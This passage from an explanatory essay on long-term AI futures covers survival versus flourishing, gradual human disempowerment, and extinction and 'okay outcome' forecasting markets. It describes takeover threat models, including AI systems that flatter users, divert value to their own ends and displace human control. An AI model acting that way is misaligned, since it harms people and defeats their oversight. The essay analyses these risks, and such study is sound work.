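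Even people who agree that the future could be much better may want opposite things from it. Moorhouse contrasted people who want the future to keep recognizably human values with those who hope for successors with radically different values. A future ruled by thoughtful AI systems might seem empty to the first group and close to ideal to the second.

### Whether people would aim for the best future

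An outcome can be likely even if it is a tiny fraction of what is possible, because people can aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but many aircraft exist because engineers wanted to build them. Similarly, people might find and choose a near-best future if enough of them recognized what was best and wanted to bring it about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to hold the right moral views. They accept that views on slavery, civil rights and democracy have improved, but much of that progress came because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. It's also unsurprising that people today approve of how values have changed, since those changes shaped their own values.

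Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people may ask them how to get what they already want, as politicians do with advisers they choose for their loyalty. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence for this so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

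The nature of morality makes agreement even harder, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which kinds of minds and experiences produce the most of it.

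MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. One group might want a happy human civilization in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as many good lives as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

Trade works less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Trade also lets people threaten to create suffering unless those who want to prevent it hand over resources. If people devote 1 percent of all resources to carrying out such threats, the future loses only about 2 percentage points of value when good and bad count equally, but it is worse than extinction when the bad counts a hundred times as much.

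A small ruling group would make a good bargain less likely, because the people with something to trade would hold fewer moral views between them. This is one reason MacAskill includes human concentration of power among the most promising problems to work on, alongside the values of advanced AI, the division of space and the rights of digital beings.

### How early choices could last

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about some early decisions because later generations might never be able to undo them. AI might expand industry so quickly that people begin to settle other star systems within decades. The fastest early spacecraft could claim almost all the resources that will ever be available, and star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. The rules in force at that time could therefore permanently determine who owns most of the universe.

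Advanced AI could also keep a human ruler alive and enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. Superintelligence might make contracts unbreakable, which would help people with different values trade but also make bad deals permanent.

A less permanent decision can still matter if it shapes a later one. For instance, a law on AI rights passed in the next few years might not last, but it could affect who has a vote when people divide up space. Present choices can therefore plausibly have long-run effects even if not every law or custom survives for millions of years. These effects are hard to predict, since several uncertain steps lie between the law and the final settlement.

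Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an online effective altruism event, disagreed about how likely such permanence is. One thought permanent lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while another thought extinction was at least as likely. The case for working on Flourishing now is much weaker if neither lock-in nor an earlier choice that shapes it is likely soon.

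The timing of these decisions also affects the case for pausing AI development. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader argued that an immediate pause would give people time to work out what they should want before AI starts to influence their conclusions. Another contributor tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because AI could by then speed up the necessary research and perhaps make the pause ten times as useful.

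### What people can influence

A large gap matters little in practice if nobody can narrow it. Forethought describes this as the strongest objection, and it is why MacAskill calls work on Surviving and work on Flourishing comparable in priority instead of ranking Flourishing first. If Surviving is at 80 percent and Flourishing is at 10 percent, work on survival is better if the same effort would add more than eight times as many percentage points to Surviving as to Flourishing.

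Participants in the debate week argued that preventing extinction has an obvious lasting effect, whereas later events can undo a change in values or institutions. One asked for examples of projects from twenty years ago that aimed to shape the distant future and still matter today. Defenders of work on values and institutions replied that AI safety looked just as hopeless in its early days, before years of research and new organizations made progress possible. That is a good reason to explore the area but weak evidence that the work will succeed, because people remember the speculative fields that became productive better than the ones that didn't.

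Work on Flourishing may have an advantage because few people do it, though leaders in existential risk already want more of it. Most people strongly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but far fewer care whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country would be worth more than $3 trillion to Americans. Critics replied that the $10 million figure is for small risks and is little help in predicting what governments would spend to avoid extinction.

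The two factors may also be correlated. Forethought cites Philip Trammell's argument that a world in need of rescue is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly governed, so preventing its extinction adds less value than it would in an average world. Suppose half of the possible worlds are well run, with a Surviving of 95 percent and a Flourishing of 15 percent, and the other half are badly run, with 65 and 3 percent. The averages are still about 80 and 10 percent, and the expected value is about 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise it to only 9 percent, a gain of about 0.9 points instead of the 2 points it would gain if the factors were independent.

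Here the link between the factors strengthens the case for Flourishing. It also suggests that better coordination and government would improve both factors. If so, the value of working on them doesn't depend on which gap is larger, and the ratio of 36 is little help in deciding whether to do so.

### The case for putting survival first

The debate week ran from March 17 to 23, 2025, five months before Forethought released the series. EA Forum users debated whether the next unit of effort would do more good by lowering the chance of extinction or by raising the value of futures in which "we" survive, and they voted on a sliding scale.

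Many of the best arguments for survival were about humility. One participant pointed out that visions of the future from a century ago, which seemed fine then, would probably look bad today, and that ours may look as bad to our descendants. Most moral views oppose extinction, but they disagree about nearly every plan for a better future. If humanity survives with its options open, wiser people can choose among them later, which extinction would make impossible.

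This argument is strong if the options stay open, but weaker if a small group or an AI system takes permanent control soon after humanity gets through the dangerous period. Survivors may also never look for a better future if they are all content with the one they have. MacAskill's answer to the problem of humility is "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without choosing one in advance. He expects it to involve very low existential risk, many competing moral views and careful decisions. People who want survivors to keep their options open would support much of the same work.

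Several participants were unsure whether preventing extinction would do any good, because they thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness if animals are still farmed or digital minds are mistreated. MacAskill mostly sets such futures aside, though he estimates that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness.

Preventing extinction also has a political advantage, because it benefits nearly everyone and can attract a broad coalition. Some plans to improve the future would instead advance one group's values at the expense of another's. One participant said that if utilitarians get an extra 5 percent of the universe, everybody else gets 5 percent less. Another described attempts to change humanity's long-term direction as mostly power grabs by people with particular values.

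MacAskill argues that his view doesn't recommend seeking personal power. In his example, people's values never converge, and someone with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold. The future then gains only about a millionth of the value it would have if that person had all the power. If careful reflection would instead bring many people to similar values, he thinks a life spent improving everyone's prospects could achieve more. This is a good argument against trying to become a ruler, but it is less reassuring to people who expect to disagree with the resulting consensus.

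The Forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to holding the debate. He argued that few interventions clearly serve one goal and not the other, and that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction risk and other benefits makes participants seem out of touch and loses them allies. Some policies do serve one goal at the expense of the other, such as a world government that prevents bioterrorism but entrenches authoritarian rule. But the objection is persuasive for most current work on AI safety, because preventing a takeover could both save lives and keep better decision-makers in control of the future.

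The debate's definition of extinction, the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, also caused problems. One participant who thought AI risk deserved the most attention still voted against prioritizing extinction, because the AI systems would remain after a takeover. Another ignored the definition and voted the other way, so people with the same forecast could vote on opposite sides.

An organizer considered counting a world as extinct if the remaining AI systems had no moral value. A participant objected that people would then disagree about which worlds were extinct, since they disagree about what has value. The problem came up again in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, a discussion of whether AI that goes well for humans would go well for everyone. One contributor asked whether AI has "gone well" if it is aligned but humans are disempowered.

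## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI system or group seizing power. They first set out the idea in January 2025. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that this loss of influence could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions.

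The argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a dictator would no longer need them if obedient AI could do those jobs.

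Each time AI replaces people because it is better or cheaper, institutions have a little less incentive to serve them. The effect on culture is less obvious than the effect on work. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would have died out, but such a culture could spread if AI did the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post that disputes much of the broader argument, accepts this point.

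Losses in one system then speed up losses in the others. Suppose AI takes over most jobs in a country. The government now gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it gives their interests more weight. It also spends less on schools because it no longer needs skilled workers. People with less education rely more on AI for news and advice, and they are less likely to demand a share of the companies' profits. Each decision may seem sensible at the time, and people do not lose control on any single day. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

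### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that taxes AI instead of workers to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. The paper argues that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and says that most of these citizens live in abject poverty.

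That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on subsidies, healthcare and public jobs. But Saudi citizens still can't vote their government out, so the comparison is better evidence that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, than that they will be poor. In a rich country of this kind, neither a survival metric nor a value metric based on income would show a loss.

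Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people even when the state has another source of money. AI could still be a harder test than oil, because an oil state needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

### Value erosion

Competition can also eliminate things people care about when keeping them is a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines people who run as software and can buy any mental skill they need. They hire specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally to make their personal decisions. People who still prefer to do these things themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and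 complex society in which nobody is conscious. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious, but competition has eliminated love, humor, art and play, and they do only monotonous work.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has argued more generally that when any human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition pushes people to sacrifice the value. The mechanism doesn't require software people or even very advanced AI.

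For example, suppose the world's countries have a total output of 100. Countries that produce 90 of it spend a tenth of their output on keeping people in charge of important decisions, and their output grows by 20 percent per decade. The others leave those decisions to AI, and their output grows by 50 percent per decade. At the end of each decade, countries with a third of the first group's output join the second group to keep up. World population grows by 10 percent per decade.

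| Year | Population (billions) | Output | Spent on human decisions | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 100 | 9.0 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 123 | 7.2 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 9.7 | 163 | 5.8 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 10.6 | 227 | 4.6 | 2.0% |
| 40 | 11.7 | 327 | 3.7 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 12.9 | 479 | 2.9 | 0.6% |

After fifty years, output has almost quintupled and the population has grown by 61 percent. But spending on human decisions has fallen by two thirds, or about 80 percent per person, without causing any deaths.

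The outcome depends heavily on how many countries switch. If none did, spending on human decisions would grow to 38 times its original level after two centuries, but its share of world output would fall from 9 to about 0.9 percent. Bostrom separately considers this kind of case, in which people who keep the costly good may survive in undiminished numbers and be outcompeted only in that their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He calls that a disaster too, because their rivals use up resources that could have gone to something more meaningful. Someone who thinks value levels off once a civilization is large and happy might see little loss.

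Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect such goods. Powerful competitors could lobby for unfair laws or steal from the people who value these goods. Those people, or their descendants, could also change their minds. And if a million people want a good to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

Governments could tax the competitors and subsidize people who keep something good even though it puts them at a disadvantage. But a country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so Bostrom concludes that only global coordination could work in the long run. He says it could take many forms, from a democratic world government to a self-enforcing shared moral code. Some of these could make permanent authoritarian rule more likely.

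Competition doesn't always have this effect. People in rich countries work far fewer hours than in the nineteenth century, and countries with longer hours haven't displaced them. Rest can make workers more productive, and countries can tolerate some inefficiency when competition is weak. Bostrom's explanation is that humanity is in a temporary disequilibrium, in which people don't yet have the preferences that would spread fastest. AI systems that can copy themselves in minutes could end that period quickly.

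### A loss that death counts would miss

The 2022 forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, so a slow population decline after people lost influence could never count as one. Suppose people lose all influence in 2060 and the population then shrinks by 2 percent a year because few can afford children. It would fall by 9.6 percent every five years, which is below the threshold even if the whole decline counted as deaths. Starting from 8 billion, the population would take about 700 years to drop below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, so a question about extinction by 2100 would resolve to "no".

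If the population stayed stable, neither question would ever resolve to "yes", but Duvenaud gives a reason why it might not stay stable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a future in which the resources that support one person could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then look irresponsible, and people would die only after losing the power to object.

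As a formula, the split that Sienicki and Sienicki make between existential outcomes with and without a civilization-scale catastrophe is:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Total existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of no recovery from it, plus the chance of permanent human disempowerment without a catastrophe. "No recovery" covers extinction as well as a permanent loss of civilization or influence. Anyone who leaves out disempowerment without a catastrophe should explicitly assume that its chance is zero. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent, one in five catastrophes is existential, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe is 10 percent. Catastrophes then contribute 1 percentage point to a total risk of 11 percent.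 A policy that halved the risk of catastrophe would reduce the total only to 10.5 percent, even though it would look like a great success on a question about mass death.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish people's present influence from their chance of permanently losing it. People under a weak dictatorship may have little influence now but a good chance of regaining it. The risk of permanent loss could be higher for people who still win most arguments with their AI advisers but are losing the skills and institutions they would need to manage without them.

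Two of Kulveit's co-authors have given probabilities, but for different outcomes. In Rob Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent and defines it as the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is a value metric with a vague threshold. If "much" means at least half, the expected value loss is at least 35 to 40 percent, however many people survive. Krueger (2026) thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity will be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either suddenly or gradually. That estimate combines both outcomes and both speeds, so it doesn't give a separate probability that humanity gradually loses influence but survives.

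The idea reached a wider public in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The "doom" in the title is gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. According to the report, researchers think the time to prepare is now, and one calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Four possible indicators

Labor's share of national income would show how much the economy still depends on people's work. If it fell sharply and governments didn't redistribute income, most of the gains from growth would go to owners of capital and land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that everyone else would find it increasingly hard to regain influence through hard work. But workers could be much richer even as their bargaining power declined. If labor's share fell from 60 to 20 percent while the economy grew tenfold, total wages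 would more than triple. A falling share would also matter less if most people owned capital.

A stable share can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of individual conversations with AI, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Wages could hold up during that period while the humans on those teams made fewer and fewer of the decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast faster growth in rich countries, but growth alone doesn't show who will receive the income.

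The share of public revenue that comes from wages is a more direct measure of how much a government needs its workers. A general strike is a serious threat to a state that gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages, but much less of a threat to one that gets 5 percent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Such a tax could keep people out of poverty, but it would also make this indicator worse by reducing the share of revenue that comes from wages. The indicator could also worsen harmlessly if a government replaced income tax with a sales tax. A forecast of labor's share of income would be a good starting point for forecasting this indicator, but the forecaster would also have to predict tax policy.

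The number of decisions that people hand over to AI can be a misleading measure of disempowerment, because people who delegate a thousand routine decisions and can change the rules at any time may have more control than people who approve every decision without understanding it. It would be more informative to measure how often people overrule an AI system, whether the override takes effect, and how long an organization could run without AI. These figures also need careful interpretation. People may rarely overrule a system because it works well or because they no longer dare to question it.

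*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated systems decide who gets welfare benefits. Citizens and officials can no longer discuss how to distribute the benefits, and the state treats protest as a disruption. Some people resist, while others resign themselves to the decisions. Complaints could then fall, and a government might mistake this for satisfaction.

The closest thing to a forecast of this indicator is the 2023 study's question about when AI would displace humans as the main influence on events. That question also covered people willingly deferring to AI, so the answers don't show when people would lose the ability to take decisions back.

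Researchers could also measure the effect of votes on policy, such as by checking how often a change in public opinion leads to a change in the law. If that link weakened, elections would matter less even if turnout stayed high and votes were counted accurately. But the link could still look strong if AI systems shaped what voters wanted. Policy might also follow voters closely on minor matters while AI systems settled the major ones. Forecasts of how many large democracies will turn authoritarian cover only part of this loss of influence.

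Only one of the four indicators, the ability to run without AI, is much help in judging whether people could regain their influence. An organization could test this ability with regular exercises, but a country whose food and power supplies depended on AI could not easily do the same.

### Ownership and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would keep their property even if their work lost all its value. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, their ability to multiply might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. Truthful AI advisers could invest everyone's money. The post therefore predicts that power will concentrate among a few owners and officials, and rates scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI as about a tenth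 as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Someone without capital would have little influence in either case, so this objection doesn't show that most people would keep their influence. It is mostly about who ends up in charge, which still matters for a value metric because human rulers might use the future's resources better or worse than AI systems would.

Kulveit argued in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks, because it's hard to invest in the whole economy while technology is transforming it, and because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. People without wages would also rely more on the state at a time when it needed them less. The post's author answered that property and wages already depend completely on the state. Another commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to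 invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, no matter how good their financial advice was.

People would also keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, accepts that AI may control a large part of the economy but says the remedy is political, because humans will retain the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit replies that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors date back to about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today the king has neither power.

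A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had learned from these examples. To the commenter, this looks more like a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. The commenter found a closer parallel in the French court, which read Voltaire, who was wittier than its defenders, and where some aristocrats sincerely came to believe that they should have less power. AI systems that produced the most engaging books and films might persuade people in a similar way. But if AI could easily make arguments for human control equally entertaining, people might prefer those.

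### Aligned AI as a representative

If AI systems are truthful and loyal, people could ask them whether a proposed change would leave humans powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control in that case, because they would hear the warning, want to stay in power, and be few enough to reach an agreement. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since they are often selfish and incompetent, and compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make important ones.

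Kulveit replied that the answer depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, and its institutions and citizens would resist. Kulveit thinks the leaders of large organizations already serve those organizations more than they direct them.

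He also doubted that wealth would protect people's culture. Consumers pay for what they want, but culture largely determines what they want. His example was anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence the opinions of billionaires. The post's author replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, which weakens the comparison.

The author is skeptical of the argument but tried to construct the best case for it. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but don't fully share their users' goals either. To compete, people have to use these systems, which divert more than 99 percent of the value to their own ends and leave users the rest. Many users prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term loss. A shrinking minority see what is happening and warn the others, who treat the warnings as attacks.

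If value is proportional to resources and the AI systems' own ends are worthless, v is below 0.01 in this future. The leaders have only a weak selfish reason to prevent it, because they will not die. The author found the story more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could work on making AI serve people better during the process.

### Whether slow change can be corrected

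A slow process should give people time to notice it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. The post therefore argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave no second chance.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how that chance could pass anyway. A warehouse automates, then a customer service department, then a factory. The government shares out some of the wealth, houses get cheaper, and people enjoy AI-made entertainment, so nobody revolts. Countries agree to slow down, but any country that cheats gains a large advantage. By the time the pattern is obvious, switching the systems off would cause an immediate collapse. The scenario shows how a slow process can become hard to reverse, but its outcome depends on the assumption that no agreement holds.

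*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a different reason for irreversibility, based on a mathematical model of skills. The model assumes that people need some ability to learn, that learning takes practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Someone who has just stopped practicing can therefore recover quickly, but someone who has lost nearly all of a skill learns very slowly even with practice. In the model, human ability stays stable until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. Occasional AI failures help preserve human ability by forcing people to practice.

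The paper cites a study in which doctors used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After twelve weeks, their detection rate without AI was 21 percent lower than before. This is evidence that people can lose a skill quickly, but it doesn't test the threshold or show that the doctors couldn't relearn it. A society could also lose a skill without losing power, as many people have with mental arithmetic. The model is most relevant to skills people would need to judge or replace the AI systems that govern them.

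Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the argument for including only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. It leaves out that people would interpret what was happening and organize against it, and that different countries would adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could transform society before such AI exists. These objections are a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, though people who resist can still lose.

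Resistance could cause a major conflict, which would change the result on a survival metric. Under the 2022 tournament's definition, a revolt against AI-run institutions would count as a catastrophe if it killed 900 million people within five years, even if it restored self-government. A permanent loss of human influence without a revolt would not count as one.

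## Betting and scoring questions about extinction and about value

Deaths are easier to check than lost influence, which is an advantage for forecasting, but forecasters also need a reason to be careful and honest. Bets and contests provide one by paying people when a question resolves. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay. Billions of people may be alive to collect in a disappointing future, but someone would first have to judge how disappointing it is.

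### A 20 percent belief and no reason to bet on it

Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if humanity goes extinct within a year. For a trader who thinks extinction is 20 percent likely, the expected payout is 20 cents, but that is no reason to buy the contract, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar.

| Bet | If humanity goes extinct (20%) | If humanity survives (80%) |
|---|---|---|
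| "Yes" for 10 cents | Wins $1 that nobody can spend | Loses 10 cents |
| "No" for 90 cents | Loses 90 cents that nobody could spend | Gains 10 cents |

Even a trader who is worried about extinction should not buy "yes" at any price above zero. The trader should buy "no", which makes money in every future where money matters, until a savings account offers a better return. If savings earn 4 percent over the same period, that happens when "no" costs about 96 cents. The price of "yes" then settles near 4 cents, whether traders think extinction has a 1 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

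*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of the reason why Polymarket and Kalshi, two big betting sites, have no markets on human extinction. The essay argues that extinction risk can also distort the prices of other bets. Traders care only about futures in which they can collect, so the most they should pay for a bet on an event E is

Price = P(E) × (1 − P(extinction if E)) / (1 − P(extinction))

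If the overall chance of extinction is 10 percent but only 5 percent if E happens, a bet on E is worth about 5.6 percent more than it would be based on E's probability alone. The effect is usually tiny, since many of the longest contracts on these sites expire within a year. In the essay's example, the effect raises the value of a bet on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from 9 cents to 9.27.

A bet on disempowerment could pay out if people lived under AI rule but kept their bank accounts. If AI systems had taken everyone's property, winning would be as useless as it is after extinction. Prices would therefore understate the chance of the harshest kinds of disempowerment more than the chance of milder kinds.

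One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes paying $100 to Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who fears that AI will soon end the world. If it hasn't by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring interest, the bet would favor Yudkowsky if he thought doom was more than 50 percent likely. But the terms also match a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept them without expecting doom at all.

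The bet uses a survival metric. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would owe the $200 even if AI systems had taken over and killed most people, as long as some survivors were still on the surface in 2030.

Hanson, an economist, has proposed selling tickets to refuges, which people would value more as a disaster became more likely. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that this probably wouldn't correct people's beliefs. Those who overestimate the risk gradually lose money, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Refuge tickets also wouldn't help much with disempowerment, because a shelter can't protect anyone's vote.

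### Yudkowsky's "okay outcome" market

Yudkowsky also created one of the best-known questions about value, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, on Manifold, a site where people trade with a play currency called mana. Traders bet on what the reason for an okay outcome will be. To count as okay, the outcome must achieve "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value", and people now alive must not die or suffer some other awful fate. The maximum is the value of a future guided by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully.

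The threshold turns a value metric into a yes-or-no question, so the result doesn't show how far a future falls above or below 20 percent of the maximum. The threshold is also high. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives are worth, on average, at most about 10 percent of the best feasible one. If he is right and none of them has a negative value, no more than half can reach 20 percent.

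The condition about people now alive can disqualify an otherwise good outcome. If AI systems killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors then built a nearly perfect civilization, the outcome would not count as okay. Read literally, the condition could rule out almost every outcome, because the market runs until 2200 and everyone now alive will be dead by then unless technology prevents it. A judge would have to decide whether ordinary deaths count. Yudkowsky made an exception for the answer in which today's civilization collapses before powerful AI and a wiser one replaces it, but not for the answer in which humanity delays AI until it can enhance human intelligence, which might also take longer than many people have left.

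The judge's ethics matter even more for the 20 percent. The table shows how three judges might rule if they agreed on all the facts.

| Future | Value grows with resources used for human ends | Value grows with anyone's well-being | Value levels off at a happy utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live happily on Earth while AI systems fill space with nothing of value | Not okay | Not okay | Okay |
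| AI systems spare everyone and fill space with happy AI minds | Not okay | Okay | Okay |
| A takeover kills a tenth of humanity, and the rest build a nearly perfect future | Not okay | Not okay | Not okay |

The word "cosmopolitan" probably excludes the first judge, and one of Yudkowsky's answers describes a universe full of cheerful, conscious life created by an AI system with strange motives. The choice between the other two judges is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem when it could not find satisfactory criteria for a dystopia.

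Even a judge with settled ethics couldn't resolve a question about value just by observing the world in 2200, because almost all the value of a future that lasts billions of years would still lie ahead. The judge would have to forecast that value and estimate how good the best possible future could have been. If AI systems were in charge, they might also choose the judge.

### What the prices can mean

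In one snapshot of the market, the leading answer, at 17 percent, was that something "just works", such as training an AI system on human data and then rewarding it for being kind. Another answer, that aligning AI turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky predicts, stood at 15 percent. The prices of all the answers add up to about 100 percent because they assume an okay outcome. The leading answer's overall chance of coming true is 1.7 percent if an okay outcome has a 10 percent chance, and about 10 percent if it has a 60 percent chance. The prices would be the same in either case, so they can't show how likely traders think an okay outcome is.

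The prices might show which routes to success traders find most plausible, but even that is doubtful. Yudkowsky warned that dividing success into many stories makes it seem more likely than it is, and a joke answer making the same point traded at 3 percent. Some answers also overlap. If AI both helped people cooperate and did the technical work of aligning its successors, for example, the judge would have to choose the main reason.

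Traders can also keep a price high because they care about an answer. In another version of the market on Manifold, where users wrote the answers, "We create a truth economy" led with 15 percent, followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" with 14 percent. When someone suggested that Krantz, one of the traders, would do better to put money on questions that resolve sooner, Krantz replied that the survival of family and friends mattered more than winning any of these bets.

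A reader's comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* described such markets as "mana-weighted polls". In a poll like this, a trader who spends 10,000 mana has far more influence than one who spends 100, even if the second knows more. The most popular answer in Kendiukhov's market on how AI might kill everyone was a "slow squeeze", in which AI gradually monopolizes resources. This result is some evidence of what worries Manifold users, but not of how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone.

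### Metaculus and its population thresholds

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people earn points instead of money, can answer the *Ragnarök Question Series* without making ethical judgments because the questions are about population. In the series, a catastrophe reduces the population by at least 10 percent within five years, and a near-extinction also reduces it by at least 95 percent within 25 years. A near-extinction could leave about 400 million people, so someone could still check the answer, but Metaculus would probably no longer be running.

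*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' creator, reported forecasts weighted by each forecaster's track record. In September 2023, these gave AI a 6.16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39 percent chance of causing near-extinction. Both figures had roughly doubled since June 2022. For nuclear war, the figures were 2.86 and 0.06 percent.

A Metaculus user had joked that the best strategy for an extinction question is to give the lowest possible probability, since nobody will care about the points if extinction happens. One commenter on the post thought some forecasters took this seriously. Another replied that the reward for forecasting this way was negligible. For a question about 2100, this commenter estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus would still exist, a 1 percent chance that a given user would be alive, and a 15 percent chance that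 the user would still care. Together, these estimates give about one chance in 10,000 of enjoying the points, so even a slight interest in accuracy should matter more. The reply is convincing for 2100 but weaker for questions that resolve within a few years.

Metaculus also has a conditional version, in which forecasters assume that an AI catastrophe occurs and estimate the chance that it kills at least 95 percent of people. The community forecast was 45 percent in an early reading, with a spread from 13 to 86 percent, and 22 percent in a later one. Other forecasts in the series gave a 30 percent chance of any catastrophe by 2100 and a 37 percent chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred. Multiplying these two gives an 11 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. The chance of near-extinction is then about 5 percent with the early reading and 2.4 percent with the later one.

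This calculation is rough because the readings come from different dates and different groups of forecasters. A conditional question is also scored only if its condition comes true, so if AI never causes a catastrophe, nobody will find out whether 45 or 22 percent was the better answer.

### Five AI futures

In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe five futures that differ in whether people survive and how well they live. They gave no probabilities, but forecasters on several sites have since assigned some. The table compares Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) with two Manifold questions, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* The last column gives each world an illustrative value, where 1 is the best.

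| World | Metaculus | First Manifold market | Second Manifold market | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI disappoints | 11.8% | 10% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Futurama: AI is a powerful and mostly beneficial tool | 27.1% | 36% | 36% | 0.5 |
| AI-Dystopia: AI brings surveillance, inequality and oppression | 24.7% | 9% | 9% | 0.1 |
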